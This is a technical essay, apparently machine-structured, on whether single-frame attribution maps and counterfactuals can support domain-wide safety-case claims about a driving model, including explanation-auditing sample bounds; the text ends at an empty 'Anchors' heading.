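# Aggregating local explanations into claims about a driving model's whole operational domain

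## Single-frame explanations and operational design domains

A driving model is a learned network that turns sensor input into perception results, a driving decision or a planned path. Researchers have methods for finding out what the network's output depended on in one camera frame, but engineers who must argue that a vehicle is safe need claims about what the model depends on in all the conditions in which the vehicle may drive. Aggregating local explanations means collecting many single-frame results and trying to infer such a claim from them.

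### Driving models

Developers build automated driving systems in two main ways. A modular system passes information through separate components for perception, localization, planning and control. An end-to-end system uses one network to map sensor data directly to driving commands or a path. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe the trade-off between them. Engineers can trace a fault in a modular system to the component that caused it, but errors in early components accumulate in later ones. End-to-end training tunes every internal stage toward the driving task, but it removes the interfaces between components that engineers could have inspected.

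In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a small end-to-end planner. It takes one front-camera image, four seconds of the car's own past motion and a route instruction (straight, left or right). It outputs 50 candidate paths for the next five seconds, each with a predicted error, and selects the path with the lowest error. The output doesn't include pedestrians or traffic lights, so if the selected path comes to a stop, an engineer has to look for the reason inside the network.

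### The operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which an automated vehicle's makers designed it to drive. The boundary has practical force. On the industry's scale of automation, which runs from level 0 (none) to level 5 (no human intervention in any traffic situation), level 3 is where the human may stop watching the road. As Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, explain, that permission holds only inside the ODD, and the driver must be ready to take over when the vehicle leaves it or the system fails. An invented ODD for a city car might look like this:

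| Attribute | Inside the domain | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Paved city streets with marked lanes, junctions with or without signals | Motorways, unpaved roads |
| Weather | Dry, overcast, light or moderate rain | Snow, ice, dense fog |
| Light | Day, dusk, night with street lighting | Unlit roads at night |
| Speed | Up to 50 km/h | Anything faster |
| Traffic | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians, from empty streets to queues | Trams, police directing traffic by hand |

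Dividing each of the five attributes into only three bands gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and a single camera frame falls into one of them.

### Attribution maps

A local explanation describes what a model's output for one input depended on. A global explanation describes the main factors behind the model's decisions overall. Most local methods for images produce an attribution map, also called a heatmap, which scores each pixel's contribution to the output.

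One widely used way to compute such a map is layer-wise relevance propagation, which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used throughout their experiments. The method starts from the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it holds among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. Suppose a unit holds a relevance of 8, and two units in the layer below contributed 3 and 1 to its activation. The rule passes 6 back to one and 2 to the other. A unit that fed several units above it adds up what it gets from all of them:

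$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R$ is relevance. Each unit passes all of its relevance back to the previous layer, so the total stays the same from layer to layer and the pixel scores sum to the output score. The map therefore divides the output score among the pixels, whereas a gradient map shows which pixels would raise or lower the score if changed slightly.

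An image classifier scores classes such as "horse", but a planner has no such classes, so *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) starts from the score of the selected path. Relevance can be negative. In one scene, an internal unit that responds to yellow road markings at left turns was strongly active but counted against the selected path, which went straight on.

Heatmaps have weaknesses that matter a good deal for an ODD. They show where the important pixels are but not what about them mattered. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a traffic light, where a bright patch does not show whether the model used the light's color. Motzkus and Bernhard add that hue, lighting and weather are hard to display in a heatmap because they have no particular place in the image. Light and weather are two of the five rows in the table above. Motzkus and Bernhard also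 found that the image-processing part of one planner tended to concentrate relevance in the middle of the picture regardless of content. The car ahead is usually in the middle too, so a bright spot there may not mean that the planner was responding to the car.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a minimally changed version of an input on which the model makes a different decision. Zemni and colleagues produced such images for classifiers trained on street scenes to judge which maneuvers are open to the car. In one scene, the classifier predicted that the car could go left. Their method, OCTET, generated nearly the same scene with the cars parked on the left moved closer, and the classifier then predicted that it could not. The prediction also changed when they limited the search to a yellow car, which OCTET shifted to the left, and when they limited it to the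 road surface, where OCTET added a painted double line.

OCTET finds these images by optimization. A generator network $G$ draws a street scene from a code $z$, which describes 40 "blobs", each with a position, size, shape, rotation and appearance. If $z^q$ is the code that reproduces the original image, $M$ the model under study and $y$ the opposite decision, the method looks for the code that minimizes

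$$L_{\text{decision}}(M(G(z)),\,y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{dist}}(z,\,z^q)$$

The first term pushes the model toward the opposite decision. The second penalizes every blob that moves or changes appearance, and the weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Working on blobs keeps the changes meaningful. Without such a constraint, an optimizer can flip a decision by altering pixels too slightly for anyone to see, and a person learns nothing from the result. *OCTET* also follows a preference that *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) states more generally, which is that a counterfactual should change a single concept if possible, and a set of counterfactuals for one image should reveal all the features that matter.

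Zemni and colleagues tested whether counterfactual images help people understand a model. They trained a classifier that was deliberately flawed so that cars on the left of the road could affect its judgment of whether the vehicle could turn right. Twenty people saw example images, the model's decisions and a counterfactual for each, while another 20 saw only the images and decisions. The people with counterfactuals then predicted the model's answers on new images correctly 70% of the time, against 52.5% for the others, which is close to guessing. Asked to describe the model in their own words, 65% of the first group mentioned the left side, and nobody in the second group did. The counterfactuals clearly helped, but seven of the 20 people who saw them did not report the flaw.

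### Clever Hans behavior

Clever Hans was a horse whose owner said it could do arithmetic, when it was actually watching its trainer's reactions. In machine learning, the name refers to reliance on a cue that correlates with the right answer in the data but isn't what makes it right. Such reliance is also called a shortcut.

About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, carry a small source tag near the edge. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an older, non-neural image classifier had learned to rely on this tag. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture weakened the decision considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". A neural network fine-tuned on the same benchmark did better on horses, with heatmaps that centered on horse and rider. But it used a different shortcut for aeroplanes,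 relying on the padding that a processing step had added at the image borders, which is mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Manual inspection of the heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed this shortcut. Only spectral relevance analysis, which groups similar heatmaps across a whole dataset, revealed it.

Both models had excellent accuracy on the test images, but this did not reveal what they relied on, because test images normally come from the same collection as the training images. If horse pictures have tags in both sets, a classifier that reads tags gets those pictures right. A picture of a car with a tag would expose the classifier, but Lapuschkin and colleagues had to make that picture themselves.

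Something similar seems to happen in driving. Motzkus and Bernhard studied GTRS, a planner that rates each candidate path separately for collisions, lane keeping, obedience to traffic lights and other criteria. They found that internal units that respond to a car ahead also influenced the traffic-light rating. They think the likely cause is that a car close in front often means a junction or a queue at a signal, so the planner learned the association. With their analysis module inserted, the planner scored 0.9987 out of 1 for traffic-light compliance on the benchmark, so any reliance on this shortcut barely lowered its score. Still, they estimated the influence from only the ten scenes that activated each unit most strongly, and an influence on the rating does not show that the car would run a red light.

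### From one frame to the whole domain

In one frame from a dry afternoon in the invented city car's domain, a car ahead has its brake lights on, and a red signal is above it. The planner selects a path that slows to a stop, and the heatmap for that path is brightest on the rear of the lead car.

At least three accounts of the model fit this map. The model may rely on the distance to the car ahead, on the lit brake lights, or on the stopped car as a stand-in for the red signal. In the third case, an empty lane at a red light is the dangerous situation. All three are plausible. Zemni and colleagues found that the distance to the car in front affected the decisions "forward" and "stop" when they let OCTET move objects, and that the brake lights did when they allowed only changes of appearance.

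Even a correct choice among the three would apply only to this frame. At night, little of a car's rear is visible except two red lamps. In rain, spray and reflections obscure edges that were clear in the afternoon frame. In another city, the signals may hang in different places, and the vehicle ahead may be a delivery tricycle. The map doesn't show whether the model would handle these conditions the same way it handled the afternoon frame.

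A linear classifier gives each feature the same weight for every input, so an explanation of one decision carries over to all the others. Lapuschkin and colleagues contrast this with a neural network that used the wheelhouse to recognize ships in some pictures and the sails or the bow in others. Averaging the heatmaps hides these differences, because the average ship heatmap is bright in the center of the image. An average over driving frames would probably be bright on the road ahead, which is true of nearly every frame and would not help anyone assess the car. A single frame can show that a model sometimes uses a cue but not that it always does, so the number of frames an assessor needs depends on the kind of claim.

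### Global explanations of driving models

Atakishiyev and colleagues wrote in their 2024 survey that global explanations "remain scarce" in end-to-end driving. They knew of one example, DeepTest, which is an explanation only in a loose sense. It is a testing tool that measures how many of a network's units a set of test inputs activates. They listed no studies of another global approach, which translates a driving network into a more readable model.

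There has been some progress since then. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) generates many counterfactual images, uses a vision-language model to describe each change in words, and uses a language model to condense the descriptions into hypotheses about the classifier's general rules. It then checks each hypothesis by editing images and measuring the effect. Its tests include street scenes, but the models it explains are image classifiers, not planners.

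Two groups studied planners themselves in 2026, each believing it was the first to do so. Both used sparse autoencoders, small added networks that represent a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognizable thing. Motzkus and Bernhard grouped a planner's features over a reference dataset and found clusters for intersections and lane markings, for following other vehicles, and for straight roads. Gagvani and colleagues did the same over a full validation set of about 106,000 samples and found four clusters: left turns, right turns, slow or stopped driving on a straight course, and fast driving on a straight course. The most active cluster in each scene identified the route instruction 98.3% of the time.

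That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the route instruction is one of the planner's inputs. Gagvani and colleagues checked for this by recombining images, instructions and past motion. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. So the features carry some visual information, but most of their variation comes from the route instruction and past motion.

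These are global descriptions, so the word "scarce" does not fit quite as well as it did in 2024. Motzkus and Bernhard nevertheless write that the field lacks general solutions for describing model behavior holistically, and they consider it infeasible to give every feature a clear meaning. Each description also summarizes a model over a dataset rather than over an ODD. The Waymo recordings used for the four clusters overrepresent rare situations, such as construction zones, by design, so a cluster's share of those scenes does not indicate its share of ordinary driving.

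## Stating the claim and the premises it rests on

Suppose that the makers of the invented city car run 300 test drives of 30 minutes each and keep one camera frame per second, which gives 300 × 1,800 = 540,000 frames. They compute an attribution map for every frame, and no map shows braking that depends on a cue outside the road scene, such as a billboard or a reflection on the windshield. An engineer would be tempted to write in the safety case that the planner brakes only for what is on the road.

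A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The engineer's sentence would be a poor claim to include in one because it covers every street and hour in the ODD, while the maps cover only 150 hours of driving, and because it doesn't define what would count as a counterexample.

### Existence, frequency and universality

Let $D$ be the set of all situations in the ODD, and let $r(x) = 1$ if the planner's decision in situation $x$ relies on a cue X. Reliance means that the decision changes when someone changes the cue and keeps the rest of the scene the same. A domain-wide claim about X can take three forms:

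| Form | Wording | In symbols | One confirmed case | A clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Somewhere in the ODD, the planner relies on X | $\exists x \in D: r(x)=1$ | Proves it | Leaves it open |
| Frequency | In at most a share $p$ of driving, the planner relies on X | $P(r(x)=1) \le p$ | Weighs against it, but rarely settles it | Supports it for some $p$ |
| Universality | The planner never relies on X | $\forall x \in D: r(x)=0$ | Refutes it | Cannot prove it |

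One confirmed case proves "somewhere" and refutes "never", because each claim is the denial of the other. Clean maps cannot prove "never". For any 540,000 frames the makers choose, one could describe a second planner that behaves exactly like the tested one on those frames and on all frames close to them, but brakes for a billboard in a street that the test cars never entered. Both planners would produce the same maps, so the maps cannot show which one is in the car. Adding more frames would not solve this, because the billboard could be in another street that the test cars never entered.

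A proof of universality has to come from another method. The usual candidate is formal verification, which proves properties of a network for whole regions of inputs. But Fresz, Göbels and colleagues note in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), a study of explainable AI (XAI), that it often requires too much computation for networks of realistic size.

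Sampling can therefore support only a claim about frequency. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) presents two lines of argument, one that developers have reduced a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and another that the probability of a dangerous output is below a numerical target. A frequency claim suits the second. Because consecutive frames are nearly alike, the clean maps don't justify as small a $p$ as the figure of 540,000 suggests.

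To count the billboard case as "confirmed" in the table, an engineer has to edit the billboard out and run the planner again. A bright patch on the billboard is not enough, because attribution methods can also indicate dependence on a cue that a model does not use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting artifacts in training data to obtain models whose shortcuts they knew. Priyadershi (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, reads the safety standards similarly. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on AI in road vehicles, requires an analysis of causes and effects, which Priyadershi takes to mean evidence from interventions rather than associations labelled as causal. Priyadershi acknowledges that this is an interpretation, since the standards describe outcomes and leave the methods to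 the developer.

Everyday language blurs the three forms. *ExSum* (2022) observes that when people say a model relies on a watermark, they mean that it probably does so in any image that has one, not only in the images they inspected. This is a much stronger claim than existence. An engineer who confirms that the planner brakes for one billboard has refuted the claim that it never does, but has not yet shown that it generally brakes for billboards.

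### Wording a claim so that evidence can bear on it

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, urge researchers to state specific, falsifiable hypotheses, and blame the appeal of intuition for misleading conclusions drawn from saliency maps (heatmaps). *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveys how researchers use such maps on game-playing agents. One interpretation it describes is that an agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would show the agent had not made this mistake.

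According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a claim that engineers can use in debugging needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention and clear criteria for success or failure. In the city car, the unit could be a billboard that someone can identify and remove. The prediction would be that the planner no longer brakes once the billboard is gone, and the criterion would be a minimum change in planned deceleration.

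The claim also needs a unit of counting. Suppose the 300 drives contained 12,000 braking maneuvers, and one of them, lasting four seconds, had depended on a billboard. The faulty share would be 4 in 540,000 frames (0.0007%), 1 in 12,000 braking decisions (0.008%) or 1 in 300 drives (0.3%). All three figures are correct, but the largest is 450 times the smallest. Counting frames makes the planner look better than it is, because the fault could not have appeared in the many frames where the car isn't braking. A claim about braking also leaves out cases where an irrelevant cue keeps the planner from braking when it should.

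Weighting can change the result just as much. Let $e_c$ be the share of driving time in condition $c$, $p_c$ the share of decisions there that rely on an improper cue, and $w_c$ the harm that a wrong decision there would do. The weighted share is

$$p_w = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, e_c\, p_c}{\sum_c w_c\, e_c}$$

Suppose 1% of driving takes place at night in rain, and improper reliance affects 5% of decisions there and 0.1% elsewhere. Weighted by exposure alone, the overall share of affected decisions is 0.15%. If a wrong decision at night in rain is 50 times as harmful, and the weights include harm, the share becomes 1.7%. Test scenarios are commonly divided by probability and risk into typical, critical and edge cases (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023, *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks*), and a claim weighted by exposure is mostly about the typical ones.

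Finally, the claim can be about a named cue or about any improper cue. Engineers can test "the planner does not brake for billboards" by editing billboards in and out of frames. They cannot test "the planner does not brake for anything improper" this way, because nobody can list every improper cue. Heatmaps don't help much with the broader claim. The explanation methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested were ineffective when the user did not know in advance which artifact to look for, especially when the artifact was one that nobody would notice, such as a blurred background.

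The claim also needs a definition of "improper". The makers in the invented example looked for cues outside the road scene. A planner might use a stopped car as a proxy for a red signal, and because the car is part of the road scene, the makers' claim could still be true of that planner.

With these choices made, the engineer's sentence might become:

> At most a share *p* of the planner's braking decisions within the written operational design domain (ODD), weighted by expected driving time, rely on a billboard, a reflection, a building or the sky. A decision relies on such a cue if editing it out of an otherwise unchanged frame changes the planned deceleration by more than 0.5 m/s².

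This is a much duller sentence, but someone could show it to be false.

### The premises between the maps and the claim

Cieslik and colleagues describe a safety case as a combination of goals, arguments and evidence, in which engineers break each goal down until they reach something they can measure. For the city car, a small part of the tree would look like this:

- Goal: the car brakes safely throughout its ODD.
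  - Claim: at most a share *p* of braking decisions rely on a cue outside the road scene.
    - Each explanation is true of the model.
    - The frames represent the ODD.
    - The summary of the maps keeps what matters.
    - The assessor has a bound on what the drives did not sample.
  - Link: a planner that relies on proper cues brakes safely.

The 540,000 maps sit at the bottom, and they support the claim only if all four premises beneath it hold.

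Engineers have little evidence for the premise that each explanation is true of the model. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) noted a lack of concrete methods for producing evidence that an explanation is correct. *SoK* (2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in computer security, reports that explanations based on feature importance often disagree about the same prediction. It concludes that safety-critical uses need an established equivalence between the model and its explainer, which a heatmap does not provide.

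Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that an explanation can be plausible, meaning it seems right to a person, without being faithful to the model. People who were hoping for clean maps will find them highly plausible. In Motzkus and Bernhard's planner, relevance gathered in the middle of the picture. If the same happened with the city car's planner, the edges of the map would tend to look clean even when the planner used a billboard there.

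Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on explainable AI and certification. Two of them pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standards but have no process for checking whether it is correct. A manufacturer that uses explanation methods can submit incorrect evidence in good faith.

Whether the frames represent the ODD depends partly on how well the ODD is defined. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* explains that an ODD is useful because it limits what the safety case has to cover, provided the case also shows that the vehicle will stay within it. Weiß, Zeller and colleagues (2024), in *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain*, treat the ODD as a model of the real world that needs its own evidence of completeness and consistency, and demonstrate their approach on an automated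 train. The city car's ODD lists day, dusk and night but has no entry for low sun. Test drives could therefore match every listed condition in the right proportion and still contain no frame with the sun shining into the camera.

Even a well-chosen frame may not represent similar frames. An expert in Fresz and colleagues' study said that testers of ordinary software make an assumption called the "uniformity hypothesis", that a result for one input holds for a whole class of similar inputs. With a neural network, it is difficult to say which inputs form such a class.

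The summary premise is needed because nobody is going to look at 540,000 maps, which would take 1,500 hours at ten seconds each. The makers would instead have a program flag every map in which, say, more than 20% of the relevance lies outside the road scene. The program would not flag a frame in which a reflection receives only 5% of the relevance, even if that 5% tips the decision toward braking.

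The maps contain no information about situations the drives did not sample, such as a truck with mirrored sides if none drove past. The assessor needs an upper limit on the share of the car's future driving that such situations will make up, and that limit has to come from sampling theory.

Doubts about the tree come in two kinds, which *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls rebutting and undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as enough confirmed cases of braking for billboards to push the share above *p*. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the support for the claim. For example, if an engineer discovers that the map method gives low scores near the edges of every picture, the claim may still be true, but the 540,000 maps provide only weak evidence for it.

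If an assessor is 90% sure of each of the four premises, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Adding the link to safe behavior, also at 90%, lowers this to 59%. But the doubts are probably not independent, and *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) cautions about a related way of combining evidence that the resulting probability is itself only a claim or an upper bound. Engineers can instead count the doubts, as *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes. If they have listed ten and resolved seven, they write 7|10. This doesn't mean 70% confidence, because the method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds.

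### From reliance to safe behavior

The link between proper cues and safe braking can fail in both directions.

A car can use the right cue and still act wrongly. Atakishiyev and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on the 3 of a 35 mph speed limit sign. A Tesla Model S read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. The car was supposed to use the sign, and a heatmap would probably have highlighted it. A more ordinary failure is a planner that brakes too late for a pedestrian.

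A car can also act safely because of an odd cue. Suppose the city car slows down near schools because it recognizes the buildings, which come into view before the warning signs. Under the wording above, every such decision counts against the planner, even though slowing down there is safe. Relying on the buildings is safe only as long as they look like schools. If a school moves into a former office block, the car may drive past it at full speed.

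Braking tests show only that the car braked correctly in the conditions tested. Knowing what the car relied on when it braked helps engineers predict the conditions in which it will fail to brake correctly.

Atakishiyev and colleagues make a related distinction. They sort driving scenes by whether the action was correct and whether the explanation was correct. In their worst combination, a simulated car drove through a red light, and the explanation, generated by a model that answered questions about the video, was that the light had turned green. A correct explanation of the same error would have helped engineers find the fault, but the car would still have run the light. A safety case therefore needs separate evidence that the explanation is true and that the action is safe.

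### Explanations as safety-case evidence

Some researchers and standards treat explanations as positive support for safety. According to Fresz and colleagues, ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise from the limits of a vehicle's intended functions, recommends analyzing interpretability to show that a model bases its decisions on relevant data, not artifacts. Developers can make this a pass/fail criterion. Atakishiyev and colleagues list "explain to comply" among the uses of explanations and expect them to help authorities assess and approve vehicles. Kuznietsov and colleagues call explainable AI an essential tool for meeting the requirements of safe and trustworthy driving. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) describes 2020 work in which Ward and Habli drew up a template for arguing that a model is sufficiently interpretable for its context.

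Carmakers check ordinary software with source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing. "Explainability First!", a contribution to the seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), points out that these methods do not transfer directly to deep networks. Other methods are needed, so it is understandable to turn to explanations. In practice, though, explanations don't always replace the older methods. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, calls explainability particularly important to safety argumentation, but the system's own models do not explain their outputs.

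Others would use explanations only to look for faults. Fresz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from interviews with experts, who saw high potential for discovering bias and errors but low potential for assurances about safety. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* similarly treats saliency maps as a source of hypotheses that experiments must then test. It also matters who produces the explanations. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) observes that many papers on explanation methods implicitly assume a cooperative setting, such as developers debugging their own model. A manufacturer who wants approval has different interests from the assessor, and chooses the method, the frames and the threshold for flagging a map. *SoK* warns that one can extract fair-looking explanations from a model known to be unfair.

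The experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed were divided on the role of explanations in certification. Some expected explanations to have little influence, because the methods are not robust enough or because performance thresholds already suffice. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, wanted to include them as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. They reasoned that certification exists to prevent harmful defects and that explanations help find them.

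Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, supply a theory for this use, although they write about safety arguments in general. They want engineers to counter confirmation bias by actively searching for defeaters and building cases against their own claims. The makers of the city car would then look for junctions with billboards, and edit billboards into frames, before they cited 540,000 clean maps from ordinary drives. If a determined search finds nothing, it resolves a doubt and so gives the claim modest support. The strength of that support depends on the detection rate, which is the share of faults known to be present that the procedure finds.

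## How far one explanation reaches beyond its own frame

The makers of the city car want each of their 540,000 maps to count as evidence about more than the frame it came from. A map can do that only if it also describes what the planner does on similar frames. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how much data an outsider would need to check this. The amount depends mainly on how much of the car's driving each explanation covers, which is probably very little for camera images.

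### A region and a rule

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define a local explanation of a model $f$ at an input $x$ as a region $R_x$ that contains $x$ and a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the model inside the region. For a frame in which the city car brakes, the region might be all frames from dry streets at under 30 km/h, and the rule might be that the planner brakes when the car ahead is closer than 12 meters.

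The local loss is the share of frames in the region on which the rule and the model disagree:

$$L(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\left[\,g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\,\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of frames the car encounters in its ODD. If 5,000 recorded frames fall in the region and the planner departs from the rule in 400 of them, the estimated local loss is 8%.

To judge a whole set of explanations, an auditor picks a threshold γ for the local loss. The explainability loss is the share of frames whose explanations reach or exceed it:

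$$L_\gamma = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left[\,L(x) \geq \gamma\,\right]$$

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg avoid averaging local losses because an average doesn't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. An average local loss of 2% could mean that every explanation fails on 2% of its region, or that 2% of the explanations fail completely, perhaps all of them from rainy nights.

The local mass is the probability that a new frame falls in the region:

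$$\Lambda(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\left[\,x' \in R_x\,\right]$$

A low local loss means little unless we know the region over which it was measured. If the region contains only the explained frame, the loss is zero and the explanation covers nothing else. If the region is the whole operational design domain, the explanation has to be good enough to replace the planner. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about explanations that select a part of the input that guarantees the prediction. For images of a fixed size, such an explanation always exists, because the whole image qualifies.

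### How many frames an audit needs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditor gets $n$ independently drawn frames, with the model's decision and the explanation for each, and must estimate the explainability loss. To test one frame's explanation, the auditor needs other frames that happen to fall in that explanation's region, so the difficulty depends on λ, the smallest local mass in the set.

Their lower bound holds for every auditing method and nearly every distribution of inputs. There is always some model, with some set of explanations, on which the method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time if

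$$n \leq \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1 - c_1 \epsilon}}$$

Here $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants, and ε is the larger of two tolerances: $\epsilon_1$ on the threshold γ and $\epsilon_2$ on the final estimate. For small ε, the data needed grows roughly as 1/λ. Their upper bound shows that an auditor can succeed with about that much. Leaving out logarithmic factors, a sufficient number is

$$n \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

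The successful auditor sets some frames aside and, for each one, collects the remaining frames that fall in its region. If there are enough, it computes how often the rule and the model disagree there. It then reports the share of explanations whose disagreement rate is above the threshold. Explanations with too few neighbors are left out, which matters if someone runs the procedure on less data than the theorem requires. The remaining explanations would mostly come from common scenes, and a good result for them could be mistaken for a good result overall.

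Pooling thin evidence from thousands of sparse regions can fail to make up for having few frames in each. Suppose half of planner A's explanations are wrong on 10% of their region and half on 30%, while all of planner B's are wrong on 20%. With a threshold of 25%, half of A's explanations are unacceptable and none of B's are. But an auditor with one test frame per region finds 20% disagreement for both planners, however many regions there are. With two test frames per region, both frames disagree with the rule in 5% of A's regions and 4% of B's, so a difference begins to show. To prove the lower bound, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct pairs of cases that stay indistinguishable until the auditor has many frames in a single region.

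If the local mass is one in a million, an auditor needs a million frames, on average, to find one that falls in a given region. Even if the city car's 540,000 frames were independent, about 58% of the explanations would have no other frame to test them.

A proper audit needs far more than one. Take a threshold of 10%, let the auditor confuse local losses between 5% and 15%, and ask for a final estimate within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. With the constants in the proof, the auditor wants about 2,100 frames in each region, which leads to these totals:

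| Smallest local mass | Average number of other frames per region in the makers' data | Frames that guarantee a successful audit | Driving time at one frame per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5,400 | 3.7 million | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 54 | 365 million | 100,000 hours |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 | 36 billion | 10 million hours |

The theorems establish how the number of frames required grows as regions shrink, but they leave its actual size very uncertain. Of the 36 billion frames, about 2.1 billion would already put an average of 2,100 in each region, and the rest is the proof's safety margin. The lower bound is loose in the other direction. With both tolerances at 0.01, it rules out only samples of up to about 12,800 frames, while the upper bound at the same tolerances is about 180 trillion. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) describes a similar gap for a different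 guarantee, where the theory required around 10¹¹ samples and 10³ were enough in practice.

The smallest local mass is also a pessimistic measure, since one odd frame can determine it. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, which includes auditing rules that predict one decision throughout a region. In their analysis, the amount of data needed depends on α, the largest number of frames one can pick so that none lies in another's region. They prove that frames with a local mass of at most λ make up no more than 2λα of the total. If α were 1,000, explanations with a local mass below one in a million would belong to at most 0.2% of frames, which an auditor interested in average error could accept. But very specific explanations produce a huge α, and Bressan and colleagues regard their result as further support for the negative conclusion.

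### The concentric spheres

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use an invented example to show how small local mass can get. The data lie on three spheres with the same center in a space of $d$ dimensions, a third on each. The middle sphere has radius 1, and the others are very slightly smaller and larger. The model answers "yes" on the inner and outer spheres and "no" on the middle one. An explanation consists of a ball-shaped region and a linear rule, which is a flat cut with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. For any point on the outer sphere, they prove that

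$$L(x) \geq \tfrac{1}{6} \quad \text{or} \quad \Lambda(x) \leq 3^{1-d}$$

For $d = 20$, the local mass under the second option is at most $3^{-19}$, or one in 1,162,261,467. At one data point per second, an auditor would wait about 37 years for one to fall in the region.

The difficulty comes from curvature. With 20 dimensions, the gap between the middle and outer spheres is less than a millionth of the radius, so a flat cut can separate them only over a patch that is almost flat. Small patches have almost no mass in a high-dimensional space. In this example, halving a small patch's width divides its mass by about 2¹⁹, or more than 500,000.

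The example is artificial, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue, without measuring local mass on real images, that a saliency map is so specific to the picture it explains that the linear rule it implies would hardly work on any other natural image. This seems plausible for driving, because a rule with a weight for each pixel goes wrong as soon as the car moves forward a few meters and every object shifts in the picture. But real frames fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so the number of pixels exceeds the dimension that matters.

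*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) helps explain why people accept explanations that cover only small regions. In its analysis, the complexity of a global explanation grows exponentially with the dimension. For a fixed dimension, the complexity of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the model's steepness to the allowed error. A developer who wants an explanation short enough to read therefore has a good reason to keep it local.

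### Applying the theorems to a driving model

The theorems concern classifiers with two possible answers, while a planner chooses among many paths. An auditor can reduce the planner's output to "brakes" or "does not brake", and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that the lower bound carries over to more complex outputs. The theorems' assumption that samples are independent is a bigger problem. A car that waits at a red light for a minute records 60 nearly identical frames. Any explanation for one frame would pass the tests on the other 59, and the auditor would have learned almost nothing about other junctions.

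The lower bound also describes the worst case, so a particular planner may be easier to audit. Even a successful audit would establish only that the rules match the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that explanations that match the model can still mislead in other ways.

Relevance propagation fits the definition only partly. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat gradient methods as linear rules in a small ball, because a gradient is a linear approximation. In a network without constant terms whose units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, the basic propagation rule gives each pixel a relevance equal to its value times its gradient. The map therefore implies a linear rule, which is exact while the same units stay active. In a large network, the region where this holds is likely to be tiny. Practical versions use different propagation rules in different layers,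 and most networks have constant terms, so the equality no longer holds. The map then comes without a rule or region, and an assessor would have to supply both before anyone could calculate a local mass or show that the map is wrong about a neighboring frame.

Shapley-value methods do not fit the definition either, because it is unclear which region and rule they imply. The best known is SHAP, which scores a feature by how much the output changes, on average, when the feature is added to different subsets of the other features.

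### Anchors

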